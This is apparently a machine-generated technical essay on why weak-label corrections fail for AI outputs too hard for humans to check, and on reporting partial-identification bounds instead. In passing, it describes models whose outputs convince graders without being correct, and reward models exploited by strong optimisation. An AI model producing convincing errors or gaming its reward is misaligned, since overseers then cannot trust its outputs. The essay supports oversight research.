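# Correcting weak labels where no trusted examples exist: missing overlap and the supervision of models beyond human ability

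## Trusted labels, weak labels and cases no human can check

A label is a recorded judgement about a case, such as that a photograph shows a dog, that a post is hateful, or that a model's answer is correct. Researchers use labels to train machine learning systems and to measure how well those systems perform. A *trusted label* is one that researchers accept as correct, usually because a competent person or a sound procedure checked it. A *weak label* is a cheap one, from a person or a model, that may be wrong. Most large datasets have many weak labels and few trusted ones, and some statistical methods use the trusted labels to correct the weak ones. These methods need trusted labels for every kind of case, which is a problem when some cases are too hard for any human to check.

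Such cases are becoming common in the training of AI models. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey what developers do as models' outputs become too numerous and difficult for people to judge. They note that once a task approaches or exceeds expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors.

### How a few trusted labels correct many weak ones

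Builders of large datasets use weak labels mostly because experts are scarce, slow and expensive. *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) lists the usual sources: software that scrapes labels from the web along with the images, annotators without expertise, and sometimes an adversary who plants false labels. Large language models (LLMs) are now another source. Developers have one model grade another's answers, a practice called "LLM-as-a-judge", and social scientists use models to classify thousands of documents. Depending on the literature, trusted labels are also called clean, gold-standard or oracle labels, and weak labels are also called noisy or surrogate labels.

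A modest error rate in weak labels can make confidence intervals unreliable. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated weak labels that were 90% accurate and used them in a regression as if they were true. The regression's 95% confidence intervals should have contained the right value 95 times in 100, but they did so only about 40 times. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found that 95% intervals based on raw scores from an LLM judge contained the true value in none of 50 runs. Collecting more weak labels does not fix this if the errors are mostly in one direction, because a bigger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

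*Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning* (2019) points out that a model trained only on a small trusted set tends to overfit. A large network trained only on the weak set can memorise its errors. Hendrycks and colleagues tested both approaches on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trusted 5% of the labels and corrupted the rest by flipping one class to another, at strengths from 0% to 100%. Averaged over those strengths, the error was about 40% for a network trained only on the trusted labels and about 53% for one trained on all the labels without correction. When they used the trusted examples to estimate how often each class was flipped to each other class, and adjusted the training to match, the error fell below 7%.

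The methods Chew and Williams (2026) describe in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* use cheap automated labels for scale and a smaller trusted set as the basis for correction. A *correction* here is any procedure that uses trusted labels to adjust weak labels, or the estimates and models based on them. It takes one of three standard forms.

*Reweighting* weights each trusted case by the inverse of its chance of receiving a trusted label, so a document with a 1% chance counts as a hundred documents. Egami and colleagues also use the weak labels to gain precision. A model predicts the trusted label of every document, and the reweighted trusted cases then cancel the average error in those predictions.

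*Inverting the noise rates* starts with measuring, on cases with trusted labels, how often the weak grader accepts right answers (a) and how often it accepts wrong ones (b). If the grader accepts a share p of all answers, the share that is correct is (p − b)/(a − b). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula, which dates from 1978, to LLM judges. With the paper's illustrative rates of a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, an acceptance rate of 60% means that 50% of the answers are right.

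*Relabelling* trains a model on the trusted cases to predict a better label from the weak label and features of the case. Lin, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels*, train a small network of this kind on 5,000 clean images and use it to relabel 45,000 others, on which they then train the main classifier.

All of these methods apply what they learn from the trusted cases to the rest of the *pool*, the full set of weakly labelled cases to be corrected. This is safe when the trusted cases resemble the pool, and researchers usually arrange for them to do so. Hendrycks and colleagues assume that the trusted examples come from the same distribution as the pool. Lin and colleagues pick their clean images at random from the training set. Lee and colleagues require less similarity. Their formula still holds if the share of right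 answers differs between the pool and the trusted set, but a and b must be the same in both. They also assume that humans can tell whether each response is correct. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026), which presents a method for correcting LLM judges, warns that the method may not protect groups that are absent from the trusted data.

### Support, positivity and two kinds of shortage

Statisticians have a precise way to state what the trusted labels must cover. The *support* of a data source is the set of cases that it can produce with positive probability. Write e(x) for the probability that case x receives a trusted label. *Positivity*, also called overlap, is the condition that

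e(x) > 0 for every kind of case x in the pool.

The support of the trusted labels must cover the whole pool. Egami and colleagues' central assumptions are that this holds and that researchers know e(x). Both are easy to satisfy when the researchers hold all the documents and choose which ones the expert reads. If they draw 100 documents at random from 10,000, e(x) = 0.01 for every document.

Suppose, though, that 2,000 of those 10,000 documents are in Welsh. A random draw of 100 will include about 20 of them, enough to estimate the share of hateful posts in Welsh only to within about 22 percentage points either way in the worst case. Drawing 400 halves that margin. This is a *practical shortage*, in which e(x) is small and the estimate is noisy, but more labelling helps. Now suppose that none of the experts reads Welsh. Then e(x) = 0 for those 2,000 documents. This is a *structural shortage*,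 in which the experts learn nothing about the Welsh posts however many English ones they label.

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, make the same distinction for medical studies that compare treated with untreated patients. If patients of some type rarely receive the treatment, estimates of its effect have very large variance. If they never receive it, the standard formula for the effect is undefined, because it uses the average outcome of treated patients of that type, and there are none. Exactly the same problem arises with labels, because reweighting divides by e(x). Where e(x) is zero, the weight is undefined and there are no trusted examples to apply it to.

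A practical shortage can still be severe. Landesberg and Narayan tried to score language models by reweighting a log of responses that a different model had written. For models that differed meaningfully from the logged one, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses were ones the new model would typically give. The reweighted scores put pairs of models in the right order 47% of the time, about the same as chance. They derive a minimum standard error that is inversely proportional to the square root of the product of this share, or coverage, and the size of the log. A longer log can therefore make up for thin coverage in principle, but not for zero coverage.

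Many structural zeros result from policy, and changing the policy removes them. Chew and Williams consider projects in which two annotators label a sample and an expert then settles some of the cases. If the expert sees only the disagreements, a case on which both annotators made the same mistake has no chance of a trusted label. Sending the expert a random sample of the agreed cases as well fixes this. *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) discusses HIV trials that admitted only patients below (or above) a set count of CD4 immune cells. Another trial could enrol the excluded patients, just as a Welsh reader could label the Welsh documents. But when the zero comes from the limits of human judgement, nobody can be hired to supply the trusted labels.

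### Answers humans cannot produce and answers they cannot verify

Difficulty alone does not cause that kind of zero, because humans may be able to verify an answer that none of them could have produced. For more than 160 years nobody could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof came as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step of an argument, and that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that humans can barely read it. The label "correct" on that proof is still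 a trusted label, because a sound procedure checked it.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably tell whether the code follows the user's intentions and is safe to run, and no mechanical check can tell them. Burns and colleagues observe that nobody will have ground truth for tasks that humans cannot evaluate. (Their own experiments tested whether a stronger model can outperform the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from, and used tasks with known answers so that they could measure the result.) Trusted labels have a gap only where this kind of inability to verify exists. The *checkable region* of a pool consists of the cases for which someone can obtain a trusted label, and the *uncheckable region* is the rest.

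People can still give opinions about cases no one can check, and a dataset may record those opinions in the same column as the expert labels, but they are weak labels whoever gives them. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to judge claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields, and included some claims whose status the researchers already knew, without telling the specialists which ones. Working unaided, the specialists judged 60.8% of these hidden claims correctly. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which they audited evidence put forward by AI agents. Their credentials had not changed, so the later labels deserve more trust because of the procedure that produced them. The researchers could measure accuracy because they had planted the errors themselves or had confirmed the claims against their sources.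 Where no one can check the answers, the experts' error rate is also unknown.

### The running example

Suppose a model produces 10,000 answers whose difficulty, d, is spread evenly from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). Humans can verify answers only up to d = 0.8, so 8,000 answers fall in the checkable region, where e(x) is above zero, and 2,000 fall in the uncheckable region, where it is exactly zero.

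Trusted labels in the checkable region are plentiful enough that sampling error does not matter. They show that the share of correct answers falls in a straight line as difficulty rises:

share correct at difficulty d = 0.95 − 0.25d, for d from 0 to 0.8.

That is 95% for the easiest answers and 75% at the boundary. The average over the region is 85%, or 6,800 correct answers out of 8,000. Only weak labels exist past the boundary. Weak graders accept 1,600 of the 2,000 answers there, or 80%. Nobody can tell how many of those 1,600 are right or how many of the other 400 are wrong.

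The question is what share of all 10,000 answers is correct. With u for the unknown share in the uncheckable region, the answer is

0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × u = 0.68 + 0.2u.

Everything in this expression is known except u, and a short proof shows that no number of further labels from the checkable region can determine it. Setting u to the graders' 80%, or extending the straight line past d = 0.8 to estimate it, requires an assumption about the uncheckable region that no trusted label supports.

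In real pools, the difficulty of each answer isn't given, and people's ability to check answers declines gradually instead of stopping at a fixed point as it does in the example. Trusted labels are also expensive, so sampling error matters. The example omits these complications so that the structural shortage of trusted labels is the only obstacle.

Researchers have responded to that shortage in four ways. Some report the range of values that the data allow instead of a single corrected figure. Others assume that a pattern found in the cases people can check continues in the cases they cannot, for instance that the share of correct answers keeps falling as difficulty rises. A third approach relies on what a stronger model has already learned, training it on labels that humans can give and using its judgements on the cases they cannot check. The fourth creates new trusted labels, using tools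 and procedures that let people verify what they could not verify unaided.

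## Why the available labels cannot determine the correction

No number of trusted labels from the checkable region can determine u, the share of right answers among the 2,000 that nobody can check. We can prove this by describing two possible worlds that would give researchers the same data but have different values of u.

### Two worlds that produce the same data

In both worlds, trusted labels show that 85% of the 8,000 checkable answers are right, and weak graders accept 80% of the 2,000 uncheckable ones. The worlds differ only in how many of those 2,000 are right.

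In world A, the straight line continues past the boundary, so the share of right answers keeps falling, from 75% at d = 0.8 to 70% at d = 1, and averages 72.5%. That makes 1,450 right answers out of 2,000, and the share for the whole pool is 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.725 = 0.825.

In world B, the model can't solve anything past the boundary, and all 2,000 of its answers there are plausible mistakes. The share of right answers in the whole pool is 0.68.

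The graders' behaviour is consistent with either world. In world A they accept 95% of the right answers (about 1,378 of 1,450) and about 40% of the wrong ones (222 of 550), for a total of 1,600. In world B they accept 1,600 of 2,000 wrong answers, or 80%.

Looking at the weak labels more closely does not help. Suppose the graders accept 80% of answers at every level of difficulty past the boundary. World A then requires only that they accept 35% of the wrong answers at d = 0.8 and 45% at d = 1. The same trick works for any other recorded feature, such as an answer's length or topic. With x for the features of an answer, w for its weak label and y for whether it is right, any world can be written as

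P(x, w, y) = P(x, w) × P(y | x, w).

Past the boundary, researchers see x and w but never y. Their data therefore depend only on the first factor, and the second can take any value without changing the data.

Every possible dataset has the same probability in A as in B, so a procedure has the same chance of returning any given number in either world. The true shares are 14.5 percentage points apart, so no procedure can have an average error below 7.25 points in both. One that always returns 0.825 is exactly right in A but 14.5 points off in B, and one that always returns the midpoint is 7.25 points off in both. Collecting more than 8,000 trusted labels from the checkable region would not lower this limit.

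Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if the distribution of the observed data, together with the stated assumptions, fixes it uniquely. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows how this can fail. If two hypotheses about the labels both fit the observed data and the assumptions, but predict different labels for the unlabelled cases, the labels of those cases are not identified. Worlds A and B are two such hypotheses.

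Zivich and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the HIV trials with a CD4 threshold, where the cell count corresponds to difficulty here. They split the effect of a treatment into a part below the threshold and a part above it, and the trial identifies only the first. They point out that even knowing the exact shape of the curve below the threshold would give researchers no information about the curve above it.

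### What weighting returns

The standard corrections still produce a number when part of the pool cannot be checked. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 answers in a pool are checkable, and experts check a random 800 of those and find 680 right. Each checked answer had a 10% chance of selection, so reweighting counts it ten times. Dividing the resulting 6,800 right answers by the 10,000 in the pool gives an estimated accuracy of 0.68.

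This total is correct for the checkable region but includes nothing for the other 2,000 answers. The calculation never divides by zero, because no answer with e(x) = 0 is in the trusted sample, so the researchers get no warning that a fifth of the pool is missing. In effect, they have counted every uncheckable answer as wrong. The result happens to be correct in world B but is 14.5 points too low in world A.

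The same error is well known in research on systems that choose actions, such as which article to show a reader. Engineers there often judge a new system by reweighting a log of an old system's choices, as Landesberg and Narayan did for language models. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) and *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) both show that when the old system never took some of the actions the new one would take, the size of the bias equals the expected reward from those actions. In the running example, a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so the size of the bias is 0.2u, which is 0.145 in world A and zero in world B.

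Many researchers divide by the sum of the weights instead of the size of the pool, because this usually makes the estimate more stable. Here the weights add up to 8,000, so the estimate is 6,800 / 8,000 = 0.85. This normalised estimate assumes that the hard answers, which cannot be checked, are right as often as the easy ones. It is 2.5 points too high in world A and 17 points too high in world B.

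The 0.85 can be read as a correct estimate of something narrower, the share of *checkable* answers that are right. *DOLCE* (2025) makes this point about several remedies for poor overlap, including dropping the cases with extreme weights. These remedies can stabilise an estimate, but they typically change the population it describes. An estimate made after dropping cases does not help someone who wants to know about those cases.

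### What a doubly robust estimator returns

Egami and colleagues' method, which uses reweighted trusted cases to cancel the errors in a model's predictions, is a *doubly robust* estimator. Let m(x) be the model's predicted probability that an answer is right, and let r be 1 for a case with a trusted label and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average over the whole pool of

m(x) + (r / e(x)) × (y − m(x)).

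The second term is the correction. The estimate is called doubly robust because it converges to the true value if either the weights or the model is correct.

No weights can correct the estimate past the boundary, because r is always 0 there. Researchers can only leave out the second term, so the estimate for those answers is the model's prediction. Suppose the model's predictions are 5 points too high for every answer in the pool. Researchers can use the trusted cases to measure and cancel the error in the checkable region. The error remains in the uncheckable region, which is a fifth of the pool, and adds 1 point to the estimate for the whole pool.

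The final figure therefore depends on which model the researchers choose. A straight line gives 0.825, the flat average gives 0.85, and a curve that follows the line up to d = 0.8 and then drops to zero gives 0.68. All three models have an average error of zero on the trusted cases, so the correction term cannot show which is best.

Zivich and colleagues explicitly accept this dependence. Their estimators use weights only where there is overlap. Past the threshold, the estimators rely on a mathematical model built from outside information, and the researchers assume that the range of models they consider includes the true one.

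### The noise equation

Inverting the noise rates looks more promising, because it uses the weak labels on the hard answers themselves. Let μ be the share of right answers in the uncheckable region, a the rate at which graders accept right answers there, and b the rate at which they accept wrong ones. Graders accept 80% overall, so

0.8 = μa + (1 − μ)b.

This is one equation with three unknowns. Nobody can measure a or b past the boundary, because that requires knowing which answers are right.

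The usual practice is to carry over the rates from the checkable region. Suppose that graders there accept 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Then μ = (0.8 − 0.2) / (0.95 − 0.2) = 0.8. (It is a coincidence that this equals the acceptance rate. With these rates, the right answers that graders reject and the wrong ones that they accept each come to 4% of the total.) But other rates fit equally well:

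| Graders accept this share of right answers (a) | and this share of wrong answers (b) | Share right in the uncheckable region (μ) | Share right in the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.725 (world A, with b rounded) | 0.825 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0 (world B) | 0.68 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | any value | 0.68 to 0.88 |

In the last row the graders accept right and wrong answers equally often, so their labels carry no information about which are right.

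The value of b probably rises with difficulty, because weaker graders will often miss an error that experts cannot find. The third row shows that if graders miss errors on hard problems 70% of the time instead of 20%, the share of right answers halves, although the acceptance rate stays the same.

Relabelling has the same weakness, and it can disagree with inversion even though both methods are reasonable. With the rates above, graders accept 83.75% of the checkable answers. About 96% of the accepted answers and about 26% of the rejected ones are right. A relabelling model that learned these two percentages and applied them to the hard answers would estimate that 82.4% of those are right, while inversion gives 80% from the same trusted labels.

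Inversion assumes that graders are as likely to accept right answers, and wrong ones, as they were on easy problems. Relabelling assumes that accepted answers, and rejected ones, are as likely to be right as they were on easy problems. If both assumptions were true, graders would accept 83.75% of answers to hard problems, the same share as on easy ones. They accept 80%, so at least one assumption is false, but the data don't show which.

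### Noise rates that vary from case to case

The two rates a and b are averages, and in reality some wrong answers are much more convincing than others. Researchers who study noisy labels describe this with a *transition matrix* T(x), which gives the probability of each weak label for each true label, separately for every case x. For a given case,

P(weak label | x) = T(x) × P(true label | x).

If T(x) is known and invertible, multiplying the weak-label probabilities by its inverse recovers the true probabilities. But weak labels alone do not determine T(x). *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows this by splitting the matrix into two factors, T(x) = T₁(x)T₂(x). The weak labels would have the same distribution if the noise were only T₁(x) and the true probabilities were T₂(x)P(true label | x).

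In the running example, suppose that 40% of the hard answers are right, 40% are wrong but so convincing that graders treat them exactly like right ones, and 20% are wrong in ways that are easier to spot. Graders accept 95% of the first two groups and 20% of the third, so they accept 80% of the answers overall. This includes 70% of all wrong answers, which matches the third row of the table. If the convincing wrong answers were actually right, the weak labels would be identical, but 80% of the answers would be right and the first row would apply. In the third-row case, the factor T₂ turns two-thirds of the wrong answers into apparently right ones.

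Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, give a similar example with three classes. Annotators label a case as the first, second or third class with probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%. One set of noise rates implies true probabilities of about 18%, 59% and 23%, and another implies 13%, 70% and 17%.

Most methods avoid the problem by assuming that the noise rates are the same for every case with the same true label. This lets researchers apply rates estimated on easy answers to hard ones. In *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021) call this the most widely used assumption in the field and warn that real data often violate it. Others have proposed weaker assumptions, such as an upper limit on the noise rates, but Yao and colleagues note that these are also hard to verify from noisy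 data alone.

Adding graders can help. Suppose that every grader has the same a and b, and that their mistakes are independent given the truth. One grader accepts a share μa + (1 − μ)b of the answers, and two graders both accept a share μa² + (1 − μ)b². These are two equations in three unknowns, and *InstanT* (2023) presents a proof by Liu and colleagues that two noisy labels per case are not enough. A third grader adds an equation for the share that all three accept, μa³ + (1 − μ)b³, which makes it possible to solve for μ, a and b (apart from a possible swap of "right" and "wrong"). Nguyen and colleagues prove a general version in which C classes require at least 2C − 1 labels per case.

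The method fails when the graders' errors are not independent. Take the pool with 40% convincing mistakes again, and suppose three graders each accept 95% of the answers that look right and 20% of the rest. All three accept 68.75% of the answers, exactly as they would if 80% of the answers were right and their errors were independent. The method would therefore return 80% when the truth is 40%. Because the graders tend to accept the same convincing mistakes, the method measures how many answers look right to people, and hiring a hundred graders would only make that measurement more precise.

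### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Machine learning researchers call the general problem *domain adaptation*. A learner gets labelled cases from one distribution (the source) and unlabelled cases from another (the target), and must learn to predict labels in the target. Here the source is the checkable region and the target is the uncheckable one. The weak label can be treated as another feature of each case.

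Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three assumptions that might make this possible. The first is *covariate shift*, which means that a case with given features has the same probability of each label in the source and the target. The second is that the unlabelled cases in the source and target are similar, in the sense that no two classifiers in a class H disagree much more often on one distribution than on the other. The third is that some classifier in H has a low combined error, λ, on the source and target.

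Earlier work had already shown that the second and third assumptions together are enough. For any classifier in H,

target error ≤ source error + distance between the distributions + λ.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that neither can be dropped, even if covariate shift holds.

Their first theorem drops similarity. It applies to any class H that, on some subset of the cases, can mark out more than two different sets as positive, each nested inside the next. Thresholds on a line do this. For every ε > 0 there are a labelled source and an unlabelled target such that, for every learning algorithm and all sample sizes, some labelling of the target has these properties:

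- covariate shift holds and λ is at most ε;
- with probability at least 1/2, the algorithm's classifier is wrong on at least half of the target.

The second theorem does not require the combined error λ to be low. It applies when H has a VC dimension (a measure of how many different labellings a class can fit) much smaller than the number of possible cases, which includes every class of finite VC dimension over infinitely many cases. The conclusion is otherwise the same, except that the distance between the distributions is now at most ε. Both theorems fix the source and target before the sample sizes, so the results hold however large the samples are.

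The proofs compare two ways the target could be labelled. In a simple example, the cases are evenly spaced points on a line, with the source on the odd points and the target on the even ones. Two labellers agree with the source on the odd points, but one marks every even point 1 and the other marks every even point 0. The learner receives the same data in either case. Any classifier's error rates on the target under the two labellers add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time under one of them.

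Assuming covariate shift does not help distinguish world A from world B. The assumption is that the same case gets the same label in the source and the target. No odd point is also an even point, so the source and target have no cases in common, and both worlds satisfy the assumption automatically.

The running example falls under the first theorem. Two thresholds on difficulty, one at 0.8 and one at 1, agree as classifiers on every checkable answer and disagree on every uncheckable one, so the distance between the regions is as large as it can be and the bound is useless.

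The odd and even points show that closing this distance isn't enough either. They interleave so finely that no threshold can separate the source from the target, but the best source classifier can still be wrong on nearly all of the target. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives another counterexample, in which a model learns features that are distributed alike in both domains and has a low source error, but still fails on the target. A small λ would rule this out, but *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) notes that estimating λ usually requires some labels from the target.

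Weighting the source to resemble the target is also unreliable. In one of Ben-David and colleagues' examples, the target lies at one end of the source, and the labels just before that end differ from those around them. Reweighting towards the end lowers the error from 100% to almost zero. They then flip the target's labels, and the same reweighting raises the error from almost zero to 100%. When the example also includes the odd and even points, a learner cannot tell which of the two problems it faces.

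### Why unlabelled hard cases do not help

Collecting more hard answers would not help developers tell World A from World B. They could run the model again to get a million more, and then measure very accurately what hard answers look like and how often graders accept them, but these are the same in both worlds.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) states that when the classifier could be any function, its accuracy on the target is identified if and only if the labelled source data, the unlabelled target data and the assumptions about how the two differ uniquely determine the target's labels. It follows that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

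Unlabelled cases are useful where the source and target overlap. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) describes settings in which unlabelled target cases provably reduce the number of labels a learner needs. The learner uses the unlabelled cases to identify which of its labelled cases matter for the target. In the running example, no labelled case is past the boundary, so there are no relevant labels to find.

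Ben-David and Urner also show how much a single target label can help. Suppose the learner knows that the target's labels are either all 1 or all 0, and that every target case is at least half as common in the source as in the target. One labelled target case would reveal the labels of all the others. Without one, the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of possible cases, according to Redko and colleagues' report of the theorem. For a million possible cases, with a 10% error and a 10% chance of failure allowed, the learner needs at least 775 examples.

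### Why held-out accuracy is no evidence between the two worlds

Before trusting a correction, researchers usually test it on *held-out* cases, which have trusted labels but were not used to fit it. Suppose a relabelling model gets 99% of the held-out checkable answers right. This is good evidence that it works on the rest of the checkable region. But the result was as probable in world B as in world A, because the checkable answers are the same in both. By Bayes' rule, it therefore leaves the relative odds of the two worlds unchanged, so someone who thought world A ten times as likely as world B before the test should still think so afterwards.

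Johansson and colleagues have an example that shows how a perfect score can mislead. Each case has two features, and the true label depends only on the second. In the source the two features always have opposite signs, so a rule based on the first makes no mistakes. In the target they always have the same sign, and the same rule is wrong every time. Held-out source cases cannot separate this rule from the correct one. For graded answers, the two features might be whether the reasoning is sound and whether it would convince an expert. If these go together on every answer that humans can check, a model that learned to track either one would score equally well there. (Which of the two a model is likely to learn is a separate question.)

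Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a predictor can be perfect on every source observation and arbitrary on the target. Zhao also describes how training itself can move a model into the target. Developers often train a language model to maximise the score of a *reward model*, which predicts human preferences. The more strongly they optimise, the more the language model may produce responses unlike those that people labelled, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons measures how well it judges responses like those it was trained on, which is little evidence of how well it judges the new ones.

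A score of 99% on held-out easy cases would still make many people more confident about hard ones. That can be reasonable if they have grounds to think that models which do well on easy cases tend to do well on hard ones. Their confidence then comes from that belief, which the easy cases do not test.

### Which assumptions would settle it

Extrapolation may still work despite this argument. World A may well be the real one, in which case a researcher who extended the straight line would get exactly the right answer. Ben-David and colleagues say that domain adaptation works in practice, for people and animals as well as machines. Their theorems hold only if we add no further assumption about how the source and target are related.

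An assumption is useful here if it rules out some of the worlds that fit the data. Covariate shift rules out neither A nor B. Assuming that the straight line continues rules out B and gives 0.825. Assuming constant grader error rates rules out both A and B and gives 0.84. The last two assumptions contradict each other, and choosing between them requires knowledge of the model, the graders or the problems that isn't in the labels.

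Even a cautious estimate requires an assumption. A sceptic who estimates that 68% of the answers are right, because nobody has verified the others, is assuming that all 2,000 hard answers are wrong.

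## Reporting a range instead of a corrected value

A researcher who cannot justify a single value for u can report the range of values the data allow. If all 2,000 uncheckable answers are wrong, u is 0, and if all are right, u is 1. The share of right answers in the whole pool, 0.68 + 0.2u, therefore lies between 0.68 and 0.88.

Statisticians call it *partial identification* when data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range but not to one value. The economist Charles Manski published such bounds for treatment effects in 1990, and Susmann and colleagues credit James Robins with deriving them independently in 1989. On this view, a supervisor should report the range the data support on their own, then add assumptions one at a time and show how far each one narrows it. A reader who rejects an assumption can still use the wider range computed without it.

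### The range with no assumptions

The range in the running example is 20 percentage points wide because nobody can check 20% of the pool, so more labels from the checkable region would not narrow it. Whether that is too wide depends on the decision. A developer who needs at least 65% of the answers to be right can go ahead, but one who needs 80% cannot tell whether the answers meet that standard. The range also widens as people become unable to check more of a model's work. If they could verify answers only up to d = 0.2, the range would run from 0.185 to 0.985.

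Manski's original bounds on a treatment's effect always include zero, because he assumed nothing about why some patients received the treatment and others did not. Susmann and colleagues assume that researchers have measured every common cause of treatment and outcome, so missing overlap is the only problem left. The width of the bounds then shrinks to the share of patients without overlap. If that share is small enough, the bounds exclude zero and show whether the treatment helps or harms.

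They also let researchers choose a threshold and treat every case whose chance of treatment falls below that threshold as having no overlap. This suits real labelling, where the boundary is rarely sharp. Suppose only a handful of the 500 answers between d = 0.75 and d = 0.8 have trusted labels. Counting all 500 as uncheckable too gives a range of 0.64 to 0.89, which is five points wider but no longer depends on a few heavily weighted labels. Susmann and colleagues try many thresholds, widen all the intervals to allow for the search, and keep the narrowest. With 162 combinations of settings, that correction added roughly 10% to the margin for sampling error.

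### Limiting how fast accuracy can change

The no-assumption range includes world B, in which accuracy drops from 75% to zero as soon as difficulty passes 0.8. Someone who finds such a sudden drop implausible can rule it out by assuming that accuracy changes gradually. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) turns this idea into a method for judging a new system from a log of an old system's choices. The method has four steps when applied to the running example.

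1. Split the quantity into an identified and an unidentified part. The checkable answers contribute 0.68, and the uncheckable ones contribute 0.2u.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the trusted labels. Here it is the line 0.95 − 0.25d.
3. Choose a measure of distance between cases and a number L, and assume that the share of right answers at any two points differs by at most L times the distance between them. This is a *Lipschitz* condition, and L is the Lipschitz constant. With L = 1, accuracy can change by at most 10 points when difficulty changes by 0.1.
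4. Bound each hard case from the checkable ones. If accuracy at a checkable point is m, accuracy at a hard point lies between m minus L times the distance and m plus L times the distance. Every checkable point gives such a pair of limits. Keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit, cut them off at 0 and 1, average them over the hard cases, and add the identified part.

For any L of 0.25 or more, the tightest limits come from the boundary, where accuracy is 75%:

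0.75 − L(d − 0.8) ≤ accuracy at difficulty d ≤ 0.75 + L(d − 0.8).

With L = 1, accuracy on the hardest answers is between 55% and 95%. The hard answers are on average 0.1 past the boundary, so u is between 0.65 and 0.85, and the share for the whole pool is between 0.81 and 0.85. With L = 5, the upper limit on accuracy reaches 100% at d = 0.85 and the lower limit reaches zero at d = 0.95. The range for the pool is then about 0.74 to 0.87, which is not much narrower than the range with no assumption.

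Khan and colleagues also consider *monotonicity*, which here means that accuracy never rises with difficulty. Each hard answer can then have anywhere from a 0% to a 75% chance of being right, so the range is 0.68 to 0.83.

| Assumption | Share right in the uncheckable region (u) | Share right in the whole pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| Accuracy never rises with difficulty | 0 to 0.75 | 0.68 to 0.83 |
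| L = 5 | 0.28 to 0.97 | 0.74 to 0.87 |
| L = 2 | 0.55 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| L = 1 | 0.65 to 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.85 |
| L = 1, and accuracy never rises | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| L = 0.25 | 0.725 to 0.775 | 0.825 to 0.835 |

Monotonicity is a weak assumption, but it conflicts with two of the standard corrections. Inverting the noise rates gave 0.84 for the pool, and normalised weights gave 0.85. Both figures can be correct only if answers past the boundary are right more often than answers at the boundary.

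Khan and colleagues prove that their limits are the tightest the Lipschitz assumption allows, even with unlimited data. Hard cases do not help to bound one another, because a limit derived through a second hard case covers at least as much distance as a direct one and so is never tighter.

They tested the method on a log of clicks on Yahoo's front page, where the site had picked the featured article at random. They discarded data so that, in the remaining log, some users never saw certain articles, then estimated the click rate of policies that would have shown them those articles. A fitted model on its own overestimated the click rates. With L = 1, the method's ranges were 74% to 92% narrower than the no-assumption ranges. At larger values of L, the method's ranges consistently overlapped with the confidence interval from the full random data.

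### Choosing L

L describes a region with no trusted labels, but the trusted labels in the checkable region set a minimum for it. In the running example, accuracy falls by 0.25 per unit of difficulty in the checkable region, so L cannot be less than 0.25. Khan and colleagues' experiment on a yeast dataset also ruled out small values of L. With 2,000 cases, the fitted curve was too steep for L = 1 in almost every run, and with 10,000 it was too steep for L = 2 in about nine runs out of ten. With L = 3 and 10,000 cases, the ranges contained the true value (within a tolerance of 0.01) in 97% of runs. But accuracy may change faster past the boundary than before it, and Khan and colleagues accept that any choice above the minimum is a subjective judgement about the problem.

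Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, avoid the choice by assuming that the curve's slope outside the observed region stays between the lowest and highest slopes inside it. In the running example, the slope is −0.25 everywhere that people can check, so it must also be −0.25 past the boundary, and the range is a single value, 0.825. If the slope had varied between −0.6 and 0 in the region people can check and accuracy at the boundary were still 75%, the range would be about 0.818 to 0.83. Pfister and Bühlmann also have versions that limit the curvature instead of the slope.

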